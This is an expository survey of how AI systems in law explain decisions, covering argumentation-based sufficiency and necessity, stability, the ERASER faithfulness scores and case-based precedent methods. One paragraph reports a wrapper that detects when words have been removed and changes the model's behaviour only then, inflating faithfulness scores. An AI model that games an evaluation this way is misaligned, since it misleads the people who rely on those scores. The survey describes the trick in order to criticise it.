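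Borg and Bex (2020), in *Necessary and Sufficient Explanations in Abstract Argumentation*, brought sufficiency and necessity into this setting. They started from Miller's survey, which lists simplicity, necessity and sufficiency among the criteria people use to pick an explanation. Their definitions are easiest to follow in a small dispute, invented here, in which a seller sues a buyer who hasn't paid:

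- Pay: the buyer signed a contract and must pay.
- Minor: the buyer was under 18 when signing, so the contract is not binding.
- Passport: the buyer's passport shows an age of 19 at the time.
- Confirmed: the buyer confirmed the contract last month, as an adult.

Minor attacks Pay. Passport and Confirmed each attack Minor, and nothing attacks either of them.

Borg and Bex call a set of arguments sufficient for accepting Pay if its members are connected to Pay through attacks, don't attack one another and defend Pay against every attacker. {Passport} and {Confirmed} are each sufficient. An argument is necessary for Pay if every admissible set that contains Pay also contains that argument. The admissible sets that contain Pay are {Passport, Pay}, {Confirmed, Pay} and {Passport, Confirmed, Pay}. Neither Passport nor Confirmed is in all three, so neither is necessary, and a judge could cite either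 one.

Borg and Bex also define necessity for arguments that fail. An argument is necessary for the rejection of Minor if Minor would succeed without it in the framework. Deleting Passport leaves Confirmed in place, and deleting Confirmed leaves Passport, so again no argument is necessary. They prove that whenever a rejection has no necessary reason, at least two arguments attack the rejected one directly. So if the judgment mentions only the passport, the losing buyer might spend months proving it was a forgery and still have to pay.

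Liu, Shao and Liao (2026), in *Beyond But-for Test*, analyse a graph of this shape to ask which arguments caused the result. Under the usual "but-for" test, an argument is a cause only if Pay would have failed without it. Pay would have survived the removal of Passport alone or Confirmed alone, so neither counts as a cause, even though something evidently defeated the buyer's objection. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

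Liu and colleagues adapt a definition of actual causation by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Each argument has an equation that labels it "in" if all its attackers are out, "out" if at least one is in, and "undecided" otherwise. To test a suspected cause, they force it to a different label and solve the equations again. They can force several arguments at once and hold others, called witnesses, at their actual labels. A cause is a smallest combination whose change alters the label of the argument in question. Forcing Passport out changes nothing, because Confirmed still keeps Minor out. Forcing both out brings Minor in and puts Pay out, so the cause is Passport and Confirmed together.

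Rotolo and Sartor had already found the same pair more simply, since one of their definitions looks for a minimal set of arguments whose removal would leave the conclusion unsupported. The witnesses are useful in a different structure, preemption, where one argument supports the conclusion and a defeated backup would support it if the first were removed. The conclusion therefore survives the removal of the first argument, which makes it seem as if that argument did nothing. Holding the backup at its actual, defeated label shows that the first argument was a cause.

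So a judge can justify the order to pay with one argument, like Judge J in the earlier example, whose stated ground was enough alone, but should give both to explain why the buyer's objection failed. The buyer also needs both to decide whether an appeal is worthwhile. The causal definition doesn't help with the grant, however, because taking away any five of the nine criteria turns that award into a refusal, which again gives 126 actual causes. Liu and colleagues leave the question of how much computation it takes to find such causes to later work.

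A comparison can narrow the choice further. Borg and Bex's later paper, *Modeling Contrastiveness in Argumentation*, distinguishes two ways of asking why John got a loan and Harry didn't. The "despite" question asks for the reasons in John's explanation that aren't also in Harry's, such as John earning more than 100,000. The "given" question asks for the reasons the two explanations share, such as John applying first when there was only one loan to give. The same kind of subtraction works on the grant. If the applicant asks why the fund chose her over a rival who met only four criteria, the answer is the five criteria that only she met, which form one of the 126 sets. A rival who met a different four criteria would yield a different set.

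### Reasons that survive new facts

The buyer's case assumed that every argument had already been presented. In a real dispute, either side may introduce another fact, and a set of reasons that was sufficient may no longer be. *Stable Normative Explanations* (Di Florio, Governatori and colleagues, 2023) and Rotolo and Sartor (2023) define explanations that remain sufficient when new facts are introduced.

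Their systems have a set of facts F, a set of rules R, and a ranking that determines which rule wins when two conflict. The rules are defeasible, meaning a rule's conclusion follows unless a conflicting rule blocks it. An explanation of a conclusion is a minimal set of arguments that supports the conclusion and defends it from attack. An explanation is stable if it still explains the conclusion, under the same rules and ranking, for every consistent set of facts F′ that includes F.

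Rotolo and Sartor illustrate this with rules adapted from Australian commercial law:

1. Engaging in credit activity is a violation.
2. It is not a violation for someone who holds a credit licence.
3. It is not a violation for someone acting on behalf of a licence holder.
4. It is a violation for anyone the regulator has banned.

Rules 2 and 3 override rule 1, and rule 4 overrides both. In effect, the law permits licensed lending unless there is a ban.

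Suppose an official clears a broker of wrongdoing because the broker holds a licence. The statement is true and would persuade anyone who looked up rule 2, but it is unstable because the conclusion reverses if it emerges that the regulator has banned the broker, even though the statement is still accurate. In contrast, "The broker lent money while banned" is a stable explanation of a violation, because no rule overrides the ban.

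Under the definition of sufficiency for classifiers, {licence} is not a sufficient set if the ban is one of the features, because some licensed brokers are banned. A sufficient set must include the absence of a ban. Argumentation systems, like courts, usually let a conclusion stand until someone shows that an exception applies, so the stated reasons omit the absence of the exception.

The definition also implies that stability depends on the contents of the record as well as the letter. If the official has checked the register and entered "no ban" as a fact, no consistent addition can include a ban, so the same explanation by licence becomes stable. The broker could receive an identical letter whether or not the official had entered that fact.

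### Whether stability is the right test

Stability suits litigation, where each party wants facts that its opponent can't undo. But for most favourable decisions, it seems too strict a test of whether a partial justification is acceptable. Rules have many exceptions, including fraud, mistaken identity and clerical error, and an official would have to rule out every one for an approval to be stable. Many ordinary decisions would fail the test even though nobody had done anything wrong. Refusals based on an overriding ban would pass easily.

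The test is too lenient in other respects. It holds the rules fixed, so an explanation that passes may not hold under a new statute or precedent. It also does not assess whether the rules are good. In the organ-allocation example, a patient with a hopelessly low medical score could receive a stable explanation that omitted the penalty for red sports cars.

A weaker requirement looks more reasonable, namely that the stated reasons should still support the conclusion after we add everything the decision-maker already knows. An official who knows about the ban but mentions only the licence fails this test, while an official who searched properly and found no ban passes, even if a ban comes to light later. The basic definition of an explanation in these systems already imposes this requirement, as long as the official enters the whole record as F and not just the facts chosen for the letter.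 For exceptions that nobody has checked, the official can add a condition to the letter, such as "provided the regulator has not banned you", so that the broker knows which fact could undo the decision.

The weaker test also takes much less computation. Di Florio and colleagues cite a proof that a computer can work out in polynomial time everything that follows from one fixed set of facts, so the work grows manageably with the number of rules. Deciding whether an explanation is stable is co-NP-complete. A single damaging combination of new facts proves an explanation unstable, and is quick to verify once someone has found it, but proving stability means excluding every such combination. Each open fact may turn out true, turn out false or remain unknown, so 20 open facts allow 3²⁰ combinations, about 3.5 billion. Programs can skip many of these, and small rule sets are easy to check, but nobody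 knows a method that is fast in every case.

### Scores for learned models

All these methods need a rule or framework that someone can inspect. A language model that classifies a 700-word review has no such rule, and nobody could try every combination of words. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) introduced two approximate measures instead. It is a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. The passages a model or explanation method picks out are called its rationale.

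Let m(x) be the probability the model gives to its predicted answer for the text x, let r be the rationale, and let x∖r be the text with the rationale deleted. Then:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because deleting it makes the model less confident, and low sufficiency, because the model stays confident when given only the rationale. Confusingly, a lower sufficiency score means that the rationale is more sufficient. A negative comprehensiveness score means that deleting the rationale made the model more confident, even though those words were supposed to explain its answer.

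The scores correspond only loosely to the logical definitions. A strictly sufficient set guarantees the output for all values of the other features, whereas the sufficiency score covers only the case where the other words are missing. Comprehensiveness tests whether the rationale as a whole is necessary, but not whether each word in it is.

The two can prefer different explanations even in a tiny example. Imagine a model that reads "great acting, gripping plot". It gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 if it sees "great" with "acting" or "gripping" with "plot", and 0.1 otherwise. Here are two rationales of equal length:

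| Rationale | m(r) | m(x∖r) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great, acting | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| great, gripping | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

"Great acting" gets the best possible sufficiency score but a comprehensiveness score of zero, because "gripping plot" can replace it. The words "great" and "gripping" don't support the prediction on their own, but deleting them breaks both phrases at once. The two scores rank these explanations in opposite orders because sufficiency measures whether the selected words are enough for the prediction, while comprehensiveness measures whether removing them changes it. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that the same reversal can occur in a four-feature model where adding a feature never lowers the model's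 score.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can favour different methods on real models too. DeYoung and colleagues compared rationales chosen by attention weights, which reflect how heavily the model weights each word internally, with rationales chosen by gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word. They averaged each score over rationales of several lengths. Gradients scored better on comprehensiveness on all seven datasets, while attention scored better on sufficiency on five of them. On film reviews, for example, gradients had the better comprehensiveness (0.142 against 0.129) and attention the better sufficiency (0.097 against 0.112, where lower is better). The margins are small, so these results don't show that either method is much better, but they do show that a developer could determine which method ranks first by choosing which score to use.

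DeYoung and colleagues presented the scores as a starting point and called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question. Later work strongly supports their caution. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a wrapper that detects whether words have been removed from a text and changes the model's behaviour only when they have. On a dataset of medical trial reports, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's task performance stayed at 58.2. The random words explained the model's answers to complete texts no better than before. A vendor that advertises a high score should therefore have to show that its model treats shortened texts the same way as complete ones.

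## How legal AI systems choose precedents, differences and issues

Logic alone gave no basis for choosing among the 126 minimal sets of reasons for the grant. Lawyers can choose reasons by comparing a dispute with earlier ones and arguing about which differences matter. Researchers in AI and law have been writing programs that do this since the 1980s, and some now use the same techniques to explain the outputs of machine-learning models.

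### Cite, distinguish, rebut

The best-known early programs, HYPO and CATO, argue about American trade-secrets law, in which a plaintiff claims that a defendant misused confidential business information. Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley introduced HYPO in 1987, and Ashley and Vincent Aleven later developed CATO from it. CATO describes a case using 26 factors, which are legally relevant fact patterns, with 13 favouring each side. A factor rarely settles a case alone, so courts have to weigh them against each other. The absence of a factor does not normally favour the other side. For example, a plaintiff gains nothing by having told no outsiders, because courts expect people to guard their secrets.

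Prakken and Ratsma (2021), in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, use three small invented cases, which Bench-Capon (2021), in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, named Deceived, NoMeasures and Bribed:

| Case | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived | deception, security measures | disclosed to outsiders, available elsewhere | plaintiff |
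| NoMeasures | bribery | disclosed to outsiders, available elsewhere | defendant |
| Bribed | bribery, security measures | disclosed to outsiders, reverse-engineerable | undecided |

Information is "available elsewhere" if people could get it from another source, and "reverse-engineerable" if they could work it out by examining the product.

Suppose CATO generates an argument for the plaintiff in Bribed. It first cites Deceived, because among the cases that plaintiffs won, Deceived shares the most factors with Bribed (the security measures and the disclosure). CATO then generates replies for the defendant. It can distinguish Deceived by pointing out that nobody deceived the plaintiff in Bribed, or that the product in Bribed can be reverse-engineered. It can also cite NoMeasures as a counterexample, because the defendant won that case and it also shares two factors with Bribed (the bribery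 and the disclosure). Finally, CATO rebuts these replies for the plaintiff. Bribery is an improper way to get information, just as deception is. Reverse-engineering is much like availability elsewhere, which did not stop the plaintiff from winning in Deceived. And the plaintiff in NoMeasures, unlike the one in Bribed, took no security measures.

Both sides choose which differences between cases to present. Deceived and Bribed differ in four factors, but the defence mentions only two of them. It leaves out that Bribed adds the bribery factor and lacks the factor of availability elsewhere. Both differences make the plaintiff's position stronger than it was in Deceived, so the defence does better not to mention them, as Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2021) remark in *Precedential Constraint*. This does little harm in court, because the plaintiff can raise them in the rebuttal, but a lender's refusal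 letter usually gets no rebuttal.

HYPO and CATO produced arguments for and against but did not try to decide which were stronger (Sartor, Araszkiewicz and colleagues, *Thirty years of Artificial Intelligence and Law*, 2022).

### How a stated reason binds later courts

Researchers use the term "precedential constraint" for when precedents leave a later court only one consistent decision. John Horty described two models of it.

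In the result model, a precedent forces the same outcome in a new case if two conditions hold:

- The new case has every factor that favoured the precedent's winner.
- The new case has no factor favouring the loser that the precedent lacked.

The winning side is then at least as strong as it was before. Deceived therefore forces a win for any plaintiff who was deceived and took security measures, as long as nothing counts against them except disclosure and availability elsewhere. Bribed meets neither condition, because the plaintiff wasn't deceived and reverse-engineering also counts against them. NoMeasures doesn't force a win for the defendant either, because the information in Bribed is not available elsewhere and the plaintiff took security measures. The court can therefore decide Bribed either way.

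Most new cases would be like this. CATO's 26 factors allow 2²⁶ (67,108,864) combinations, and Bench-Capon and Atkinson think it unrealistic to expect enough precedents to give much guidance.

The reason model binds more cases because it uses the court's stated reason, which may include only some of the factors that favored the winner. A new case needs to contain only the factors in that reason, although it still can't contain new factors for the loser. Suppose the court in Deceived wrote that the plaintiff won because of the deception, and gave no weight to the security measures. A later plaintiff who had suffered the same deception but taken no security measures could then rely on Deceived. If the court had given both factors as its reason, a later court could distinguish Deceived. The six factors in the three cases allow 64 combinations. Deceived settles 8 of them if the stated reason includes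 both factors, and 16 if it includes only the deception.

A court that omits a factor favoring the winner from its stated reason changes the law, because a shorter reason binds more cases. By contrast, a lender that omits credit history from a refusal letter doesn't change the applicant's score. Judge J had two sufficient grounds but stated only one, so only that one became a precedent for later courts. Bench-Capon and Atkinson discuss real decisions in which a court gave several grounds and called each one sufficient. They suggest recording every ground as a separate rule, which works well for the grounds a court discloses but can't recover undisclosed ones.

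The result model doesn't depend on the court's wording in this way, but it constrains far fewer cases. Neither model guarantees how real courts will behave, because courts don't always respect such constraints.

### What the court said about Lynchburg Lemonade

A court's reason can be difficult to find, as in *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, decided by the Alabama Court of Civil Appeals in 1987. Tony Mason owned a restaurant in Huntsville, where he mixed whiskey, triple sec, sweet and sour mix and 7-Up into a drink he called Lynchburg Lemonade. He told the recipe only to his bartenders, who prepared the drink out of customers' sight. A sales representative for the distillery learned the recipe, and about a year later the company was developing a national promotion for the drink. The defendants argued that the recipe was not a trade secret because others could easily copy it, and one of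 their witnesses said he could reproduce it after a taste.

Researchers usually code the question of whether the recipe in Mason was a trade secret as having two factors for the plaintiff (security measures and a unique product) and one for the defendant (reverse-engineerable). Under the result model, the plaintiff in Bribed can't rely on Mason, because the product in Bribed isn't unique. But Bench-Capon quotes the passage in which the court rejected the copying argument, and points out that it doesn't mention uniqueness. He concludes that security measures were enough to outweigh ease of copying. If so, the plaintiff in Bribed can rely on Mason, because Bribed also has security measures on one side and reverse-engineering on the other.

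The full opinion is less clear. Just after the passage Bench-Capon quotes, the court adds that a secret may lie in combining known ingredients into a product better than those of competitors, and that the exclusive sale of the drink was obviously of great value to Mason. These remarks sound a lot like an appeal to uniqueness. In the same year, Bench-Capon and Atkinson first coded uniqueness as the winning factor on this point, then said in a footnote that the court had apparently used the security measures instead. Whoever codes an opinion chooses among reasons the court has already selected, and different readings make the precedent bind different cases.

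The court also decided less than either reading suggests. It held only that Mason had produced a "scintilla" of evidence that his recipe was a trade secret, enough for a jury to decide the question. It called the evidence about copying a strong factor against him. The jury had awarded Mason one dollar, and the appeal court sent the case back because the jury should have been able to consider punitive damages. "Security measures outweigh ease of copying" is therefore a stronger rule than the court laid down. Sartor and colleagues describe an older proposal by Carole Hafner and Don Berman to record the procedural stage of every precedent, since a ruling that evidence may go to a jury gives different support from a final verdict. Few researchers seem to have followed it up.

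### Explaining a classifier with its training data

Prakken and Ratsma use precedents to explain the output of a machine-learning classifier. They treat its training data as decided cases, the new input as a new case, and the output as the ruling. Their method needs the training data and the output but no access to the model's internals, so it shows how precedents could justify an output, not how the model arrived at it. HYPO and CATO generated arguments about an outcome that was still open, whereas this method starts with a given outcome and searches for the best defence of it.

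The method begins with the relevant differences between a precedent and the new case. If both have the same outcome, a difference is relevant when it makes the new case weaker, either because the new case lacks a factor that favoured the outcome or because it has an additional factor against that outcome. If the outcomes are opposite, a difference is relevant when it could explain why. Either the new case has a factor for its own outcome that the precedent lacked, or the precedent had a factor for its outcome that the new case lacks.

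Suppose a classifier has decided Bribed for the plaintiff. Writing D for the set of relevant differences:

D(Deceived, Bribed) = {deception, reverse-engineerable}

D(NoMeasures, Bribed) = {security measures, available elsewhere}

The bribery is a difference between Deceived and Bribed, but it isn't a relevant one because it helps the plaintiff. Under the result model, an outcome is forced exactly when some precedent with that outcome has no relevant differences from the new case.

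The program then picks a best precedent, which must have the same outcome as the new case and share at least one factor favouring that outcome. A precedent is ruled out if another that meets these conditions has a set of differences that is a proper subset of its own. In the example, Deceived is the only candidate. With more data, ties are common. If one precedent differs from the new case only in the deception, and another differs only in the disclosure and the reverse-engineering, neither set contains the other, so both precedents count as best even though the second has twice as many differences.

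An imaginary dialogue follows, in which a proponent defends the outcome and an opponent attacks it. The proponent cites Deceived. The opponent can object that the deception is missing, that the reverse-engineering is new, or that NoMeasures went the other way. The proponent can play down a difference in two ways:

- **Substitution.** Bribery takes the place of deception, because both are questionable ways to obtain a secret. Similarly, reverse-engineering takes the place of availability elsewhere.
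- **Cancellation.** The information in Bribed is not available elsewhere, which makes up for the missing deception. Or the bribery makes up for the reverse-engineering.

After both substitutions, Deceived becomes a hypothetical precedent that the plaintiff won on exactly the facts of Bribed. NoMeasures can't match Bribed more closely than this does, so the opponent has no reply and the proponent wins.

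This dialogue is most useful for listing what the reader has to accept: that bribery is as bad as deception, and that reverse-engineering is no worse for the plaintiff than availability elsewhere. The defendant can dispute both claims. The proponent's win is much less informative. Prakken and Ratsma prove that the proponent can always win if there is a suitable precedent to cite, because the rules allow the reply that a difference doesn't matter.

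A classifier that decided Bribed for the defendant could therefore have a winning dialogue too. The defendant's side would cite NoMeasures, substitute reverse-engineering for availability elsewhere, and assert that the plaintiff's security measures make no difference. Prakken and Ratsma say the dialogue reveals the assumptions under which an output is justified, and that these can give the reader grounds to criticise it.

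The differences also depend on how finely someone describes the cases. Prakken and Ratsma give a second version of the example that replaces some yes-or-no factors with dimensions, which can take a range of values. The plaintiff in Deceived restricted entry by visitors, whereas the plaintiff in Bribed took the weaker measure of only controlling access to the premises. The two cases shared security measures in the first version, but in this one the measures are a relevant difference that the defendant can use.

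### Ties and trivial explanations in three datasets

Prakken and Ratsma tested the method on three public datasets. Churn records whether customers cancelled a telecoms subscription, Mushroom classifies mushrooms as edible or poisonous, and Admission concerns applicants to master's programmes. They used each feature's correlation with the outcome to decide which outcome it favoured. They warn that this can go wrong when features interact, for example if a purple colour suggests that a mushroom is edible only when the mushroom is large.

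They then treated each case in turn as the new case, with all the others as possible precedents. They called an explanation trivial if the cited precedent had no relevant differences from the new case, so there was nothing to distinguish or play down.

| | Mushroom | Churn | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 8,124 | 7,032 | 500 |
| Average number of tied best precedents | 82.4 | 76.7 | 105.9 |
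| The same, for non-trivial explanations only | 9.1 | 18.9 | 6.2 |
| Cases with a trivial explanation | 99.8% | 91.5% | 92.0% |
| Cases where a precedent forced the opposite outcome | 1.2% | 51.6% | 20.2% |

Because about 77 precedents tie for a typical Churn customer, a company using this method could choose which one to show. Prakken and Ratsma concede that the choice is somewhat arbitrary without further criteria.

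Trivial explanations are more common in larger datasets, which are more likely to contain a precedent without relevant differences. With only 500 Churn cases, 62.2% of the explanations were trivial. A trivial explanation means that a precedent forces the outcome, so it isn't necessarily a bad one, but another precedent may force the opposite outcome. From the table, at least 43% of Churn customers must have had precedents without relevant differences on both sides (91.5% plus 51.6%, minus 100%). For those customers, the company could cite an apparently decisive precedent whichever way its model decided.

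The researchers also tested the method on the predictions of real classifiers. On Admission, 95.1% of correct predictions and 68.8% of incorrect ones had trivial explanations, so a perfect precedent was some evidence that the prediction was right. On the full Churn dataset, the figures were 96.9% and 93.5%, so a perfect precedent was almost no evidence that the prediction was right.

Disclosing when precedents conflict would be more informative. The best Churn classifier had an F1-score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.891 on cases without a conflict and 0.722 on cases with one.

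A more encouraging result came from samples of 500 cases from each of three datasets. In all but one of the 1,500 cases, the proponent could defend at least one best precedent without simply asserting that a difference didn't matter. The program could instead point to a feature that favored the outcome more than it did in the precedent, though it did not have to show that this feature mattered as much as the difference.

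Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2022), in *Justification in Case-Based Reasoning*, reduced the number of ties by redefining the best precedent as the one with the fewest features on which the new case is weaker, with ties broken by the number of identical feature values. This cut the average number of best precedents to 5.6 on Mushroom, 2.1 on Churn and 2.6 on Admission. The definition counts all features equally, so a precedent that differs in one crucial feature ranks above one that differs in two minor ones, and they describe it as still somewhat ad hoc. They also suggest conditions that any claim of compensation should meet. For example, if bribery makes up for a missing factor, then bribery plus further points for the plaintiff might be expected to do so too. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2026), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, later ran the theory on more datasets to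 find out which kinds it suits.

None of these tests involved people reading the explanations. Prakken and Ratsma mention one study in which explanations that cited past cases made decisions seem less just than other kinds of explanation. They suggest that people may have understood the case-based explanations better, but the study didn't measure understanding. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, argue that argumentation is the best basis for explaining legal AI, but list testing in real judicial settings as future work.

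### Selecting by contested issue

Bench-Capon mainly objects that the dialogue presents every possible rebuttal and leaves the reader to work out which ones succeed. Some make little sense, such as the claim that bribery cancels reverse-engineering. Bribery concerns how the defendant got the information, while reverse-engineering concerns whether the information was worth protecting.

He proposes to organise explanations by issue, as CATO did. To win, a plaintiff must show that the information was a trade secret and that the defendant misappropriated it. The information is a trade secret if it was valuable and the plaintiff kept it adequately secret. The defendant misappropriated it by using improper means or by breaching a confidence. Bench-Capon assigns each factor to one or more of these issues, and counts an issue as contested if both sides have a factor in it. For Bribed this gives:

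| Issue | For the plaintiff | For the defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Was secrecy maintained? | security measures | disclosed to outsiders |
| Was the information valuable? | security measures | reverse-engineerable |
| Did the defendant use improper means? | bribery | none |

The explanation covers only the contested issues. In Deceived, the plaintiff won despite the disclosure, so security measures outweigh disclosure. On Bench-Capon's reading of Mason, security measures also outweigh reverse-engineering. The plaintiff therefore wins both contested issues as well as the uncontested one, so the precedents settle a case they left open when the program compared whole cases.

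This removes a large part of the dialogue. The objection about the missing deception and both replies to it disappear, because nobody disputes that the defendant used improper means and it doesn't matter which. The reply that bribery cancels reverse-engineering also disappears, because the two belong to different issues. The objection about reverse-engineering remains, with its sensible reply. So does the counterexample NoMeasures, to which the program replies that the plaintiff in that case took no security measures.

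Mason would be hard to use in any other way, because its defendants were accused of breaching a confidence, not of bribery. Under either of Horty's models, that difference would distinguish the whole case from Bribed, but it does not affect whether the information was valuable.

Working by issue also lets a system decide more cases from the same precedents. Bench-Capon calculates that no issue in his scheme depends on more than five considerations, which allow 32 combinations, so fewer than 150 precedents could settle every issue. He and Atkinson also worked through six real trade-secrets cases in sequence. In three of them, the earlier cases seemed to make the result obvious. The reason model settled only one of these three when applied to whole cases, but all three when applied issue by issue. They also cite Issue-Based Prediction, a program that made a prediction, right or wrong, in 99.5%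 of cases, compared with 73.1% for a system that considered cases as a whole.

Readers who want more can ask "So?" to learn why an issue matters or "Why?" to see what supports a finding. If a reader asks "So?" about the disclosure in Bribed, the system answers that secrecy was maintained. If the reader asks again, it answers that the information was a trade secret. This seems to suit lawyers, who already know the structure of the law and can tell what the short version leaves out.

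### When an uncontested issue should have been contested

Bench-Capon's short explanation of Bribed leaves out the bribery because nobody disputes it. But the bribery is a necessary reason, in the sense defined earlier, because nothing else in the case shows misappropriation and the plaintiff would have lost without it. If somebody does dispute the bribery, or would if they knew about it, the explanation has omitted the reason they most need to see.

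An issue can look uncontested because someone missed a factor. Suppose the defendant in Bribed had developed the information independently. Under Bench-Capon and Atkinson's grouping, this favors the defendant on the issue of improper means. If whoever coded the case overlooked it, the explanation would discuss only secrecy and value. The defendant might then appeal on those two issues, where the precedents are against it, without learning that the program's analysis had left out independent development, the defendant's best argument.

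The definition of a contested issue also leaves out disputes about the facts. Once someone enters bribery in the record, the issue has a factor on only one side and counts as uncontested, even if the defendant denies paying a bribe, because a denial isn't a factor. Bench-Capon treats reasoning with cases as having two stages, in which people first decide which factors apply and then compare precedents. He accepts that the first stage is open to debate, but the short explanation covers only the second.

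In the longer dialogue, the defendant would have seen the bribery because the proponent compares it with deception, but with selection by issue, the defendant has to keep asking "Why?" to find it. Undisputed points may also be checked less. Bench-Capon's sample answers for Bribed end by stating that the defendant obtained the information by deception, when the defendant actually used bribery.

The risk is greater outside court. The parties to a lawsuit have usually said what they dispute before the judge writes an opinion, but a lender writes its refusal before the applicant has had a chance to dispute anything. If the credit file wrongly records a missed payment, and the applicant has nothing in their favour on that issue, a program that selects by contested issue would treat the missed payment as undisputed and leave it out of the explanation. Listing the uncontested findings in a line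 or two, without arguing for them, would let the applicant spot the mistake.

The choice of issues can determine who wins. In Bench-Capon and Atkinson's grouping, security measures count only towards secrecy, so the plaintiff in Bribed would have nothing to counter reverse-engineering on the issue of value, and would lose. Bench-Capon adds security measures to the value issue because he thinks Mason supports it, and notes that his model would otherwise fail. He may well be right about the law, but someone who reads only the explanation cannot tell that the result depended on this decision.

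### Lean explanations

In *Explanation for Case-Based Reasoning via Abstract Argumentation*, Čyras, Satoh and Toni shorten explanations by removing precedents instead of issues. Their method starts from a default outcome and treats past cases as arguments for or against it. A past case attacks another with the opposite outcome if it has all of that case's features and more, and no case with the attacker's outcome has a set of features in between. The new case attacks every past case that has a feature the new case lacks, removing that past case from consideration.

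In one example, Bob wants to know if he can charge between £800 and £900 a month for a small room with an en-suite bathroom in an open-plan flat whose building has a gym. The default is that he can. A past case in which a small room did not rent in that range attacks the default. Another case, in which a small en-suite room did rent in that range, defeats the attack. A case with a small room in an open-plan flat defeats it equally well, so there are two explanations, neither of which mentions the gym.

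A lean explanation leaves out any past case that has no features in common with the new one. An ordinary explanation may include such cases as objections that are then dismissed as irrelevant, and a large collection could supply hundreds of them. Leaving them out is much safer than leaving out an uncontested issue, because the new case would have defeated them anyway. But if every objection was irrelevant, the lean explanation consists only of the default outcome, with no reason why it was the default.

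The method does badly on Bribed. The information in both precedents was available elsewhere, but the information in Bribed was not, so the new case defeats both precedents. The side that the designer chose as the default then wins. A lean explanation doesn't help, because both precedents share a factor with Bribed and so count as relevant. If the plaintiff is the default, the explanation includes NoMeasures and its dismissal but omits Deceived.

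As Prakken and Ratsma point out, this happens because the method doesn't record which side a feature favours. If a plaintiff had won a case with all the facts of Bribed even though the information was also available elsewhere, that case would be an excellent precedent for the plaintiff in Bribed, whose own case is stronger. Prakken and Ratsma's method would cite it without needing anything more, but Čyras and colleagues' method would discard it because of the extra feature. *Supported Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning* (2025) extends their approach by letting past cases support those with the same outcome as well as attack those with a different one.

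### Conflicting precedents, hierarchies and language models

Much of the recent work deals with a problem that the Churn data exposed: real collections of cases contradict themselves. The original reason model assumes that they don't. *An Argumentative Explanation Framework for Generalized Reason Model with Inconsistent Precedents* (Fungwacharakorn, Bourgne and Satoh, 2025) develops explanations for a version that drops this assumption. *Rule-based Deontic Case-based Reasoning* (Rotolo, Di Florio and Governatori, 2025), presented at ICAIL, the main international conference on AI and law, gives a way to check AI predictions of judgments against case collections that may be inconsistent or incomplete.

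When precedents conflict, lawyers often ask which court decided each case and when. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which one precedent requires a win for the plaintiff and another a win for the defendant. In *Rule-based Classifier Models* (ICAIL 2025), Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo show how a legal classifier could take into account the dates of decisions and the hierarchy of courts. An explanation therefore needs to include more than a precedent's factors, because a reader whose case matches the precedent perfectly also needs to know whether a higher court has since decided otherwise.

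Researchers also disagree about how to represent intermediate findings, such as whether secrecy was maintained, that connect the basic facts to the final outcome. In several papers, Bench-Capon has criticised models that include these findings for ignoring how strongly the facts establish each one. For example, strict security measures and barely adequate ones might both establish that secrecy was maintained, and the rest of the argument would then ignore the difference between them. In *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint*, Prakken and van Woerkom (2025) reply that some of his examples treat the intermediate findings as matters of degree, and that a version of the model that uses dimensions gives the right answers in those examples. *Hierarchical models of precedential constraint* (2026) compares four models, with and without intermediate findings and with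 and without degrees, and finds that a conclusion they force stays forced when someone adds precedents or facts. This resembles the stability discussed earlier, except that the collection of precedents can grow too.

This dispute matters for explanations because an intermediate finding is an obvious place to end one. "You kept the information secret" is shorter than a list of security measures, but it doesn't show how close the decision was.

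All these systems need someone to code the cases by factor. Language models can work from ordinary text, and researchers have begun to test whether they handle factors the same way. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) tests whether they can find distinctions between cases and judge how much those distinctions matter, as CATO did. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) examines whether CATO's 26 factors can be read from a model's internal activity.

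However, language models don't necessarily use precedents the way lawyers do. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested six Claude and GPT models that had to approve or deny a new case after seeing some past ones. When the past cases came without their outcomes, all six models were less likely to approve the new case if the facts of the past cases called for approval than if they called for denial. We would expect the opposite from a lawyer reasoning by analogy. Perhaps a new case looks weak beside strong ones. In Prakken and Ratsma's method, the program chooses a precedent after the classifier has decided, so a poor choice harms only the explanation. But if a language model reads the precedents before it decides, whoever selects them can also change the decision.

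## Stated reasons and the reasons a system acted on

Prakken and Ratsma's program cites a precedent to defend a ruling that a classifier has already made, possibly on different grounds. Suppose the classifier that decided Bribed for the plaintiff had learned only that plaintiffs who take security measures tend to win. The program would still cite Deceived and argue that bribery is as bad as deception. If the defendant showed that this was a poor comparison, the argument would fail, but the classifier would give the same output because it never used the bribery.

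In *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, Prakken and Ratsma accept that the explanation "can fully deviate from the way the prediction model works". In the terms used here, their program produces justifications rather than explanations. They add that a mismatch can be useful, because if the precedents don't support an output, either the classifier or the argument model may be wrong.

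A good argument for a decision is useful to someone checking the decision, even if the system reached it in some other way. It is less clear that the person affected should accept such an argument.

### Rudin's objection to separate explainers

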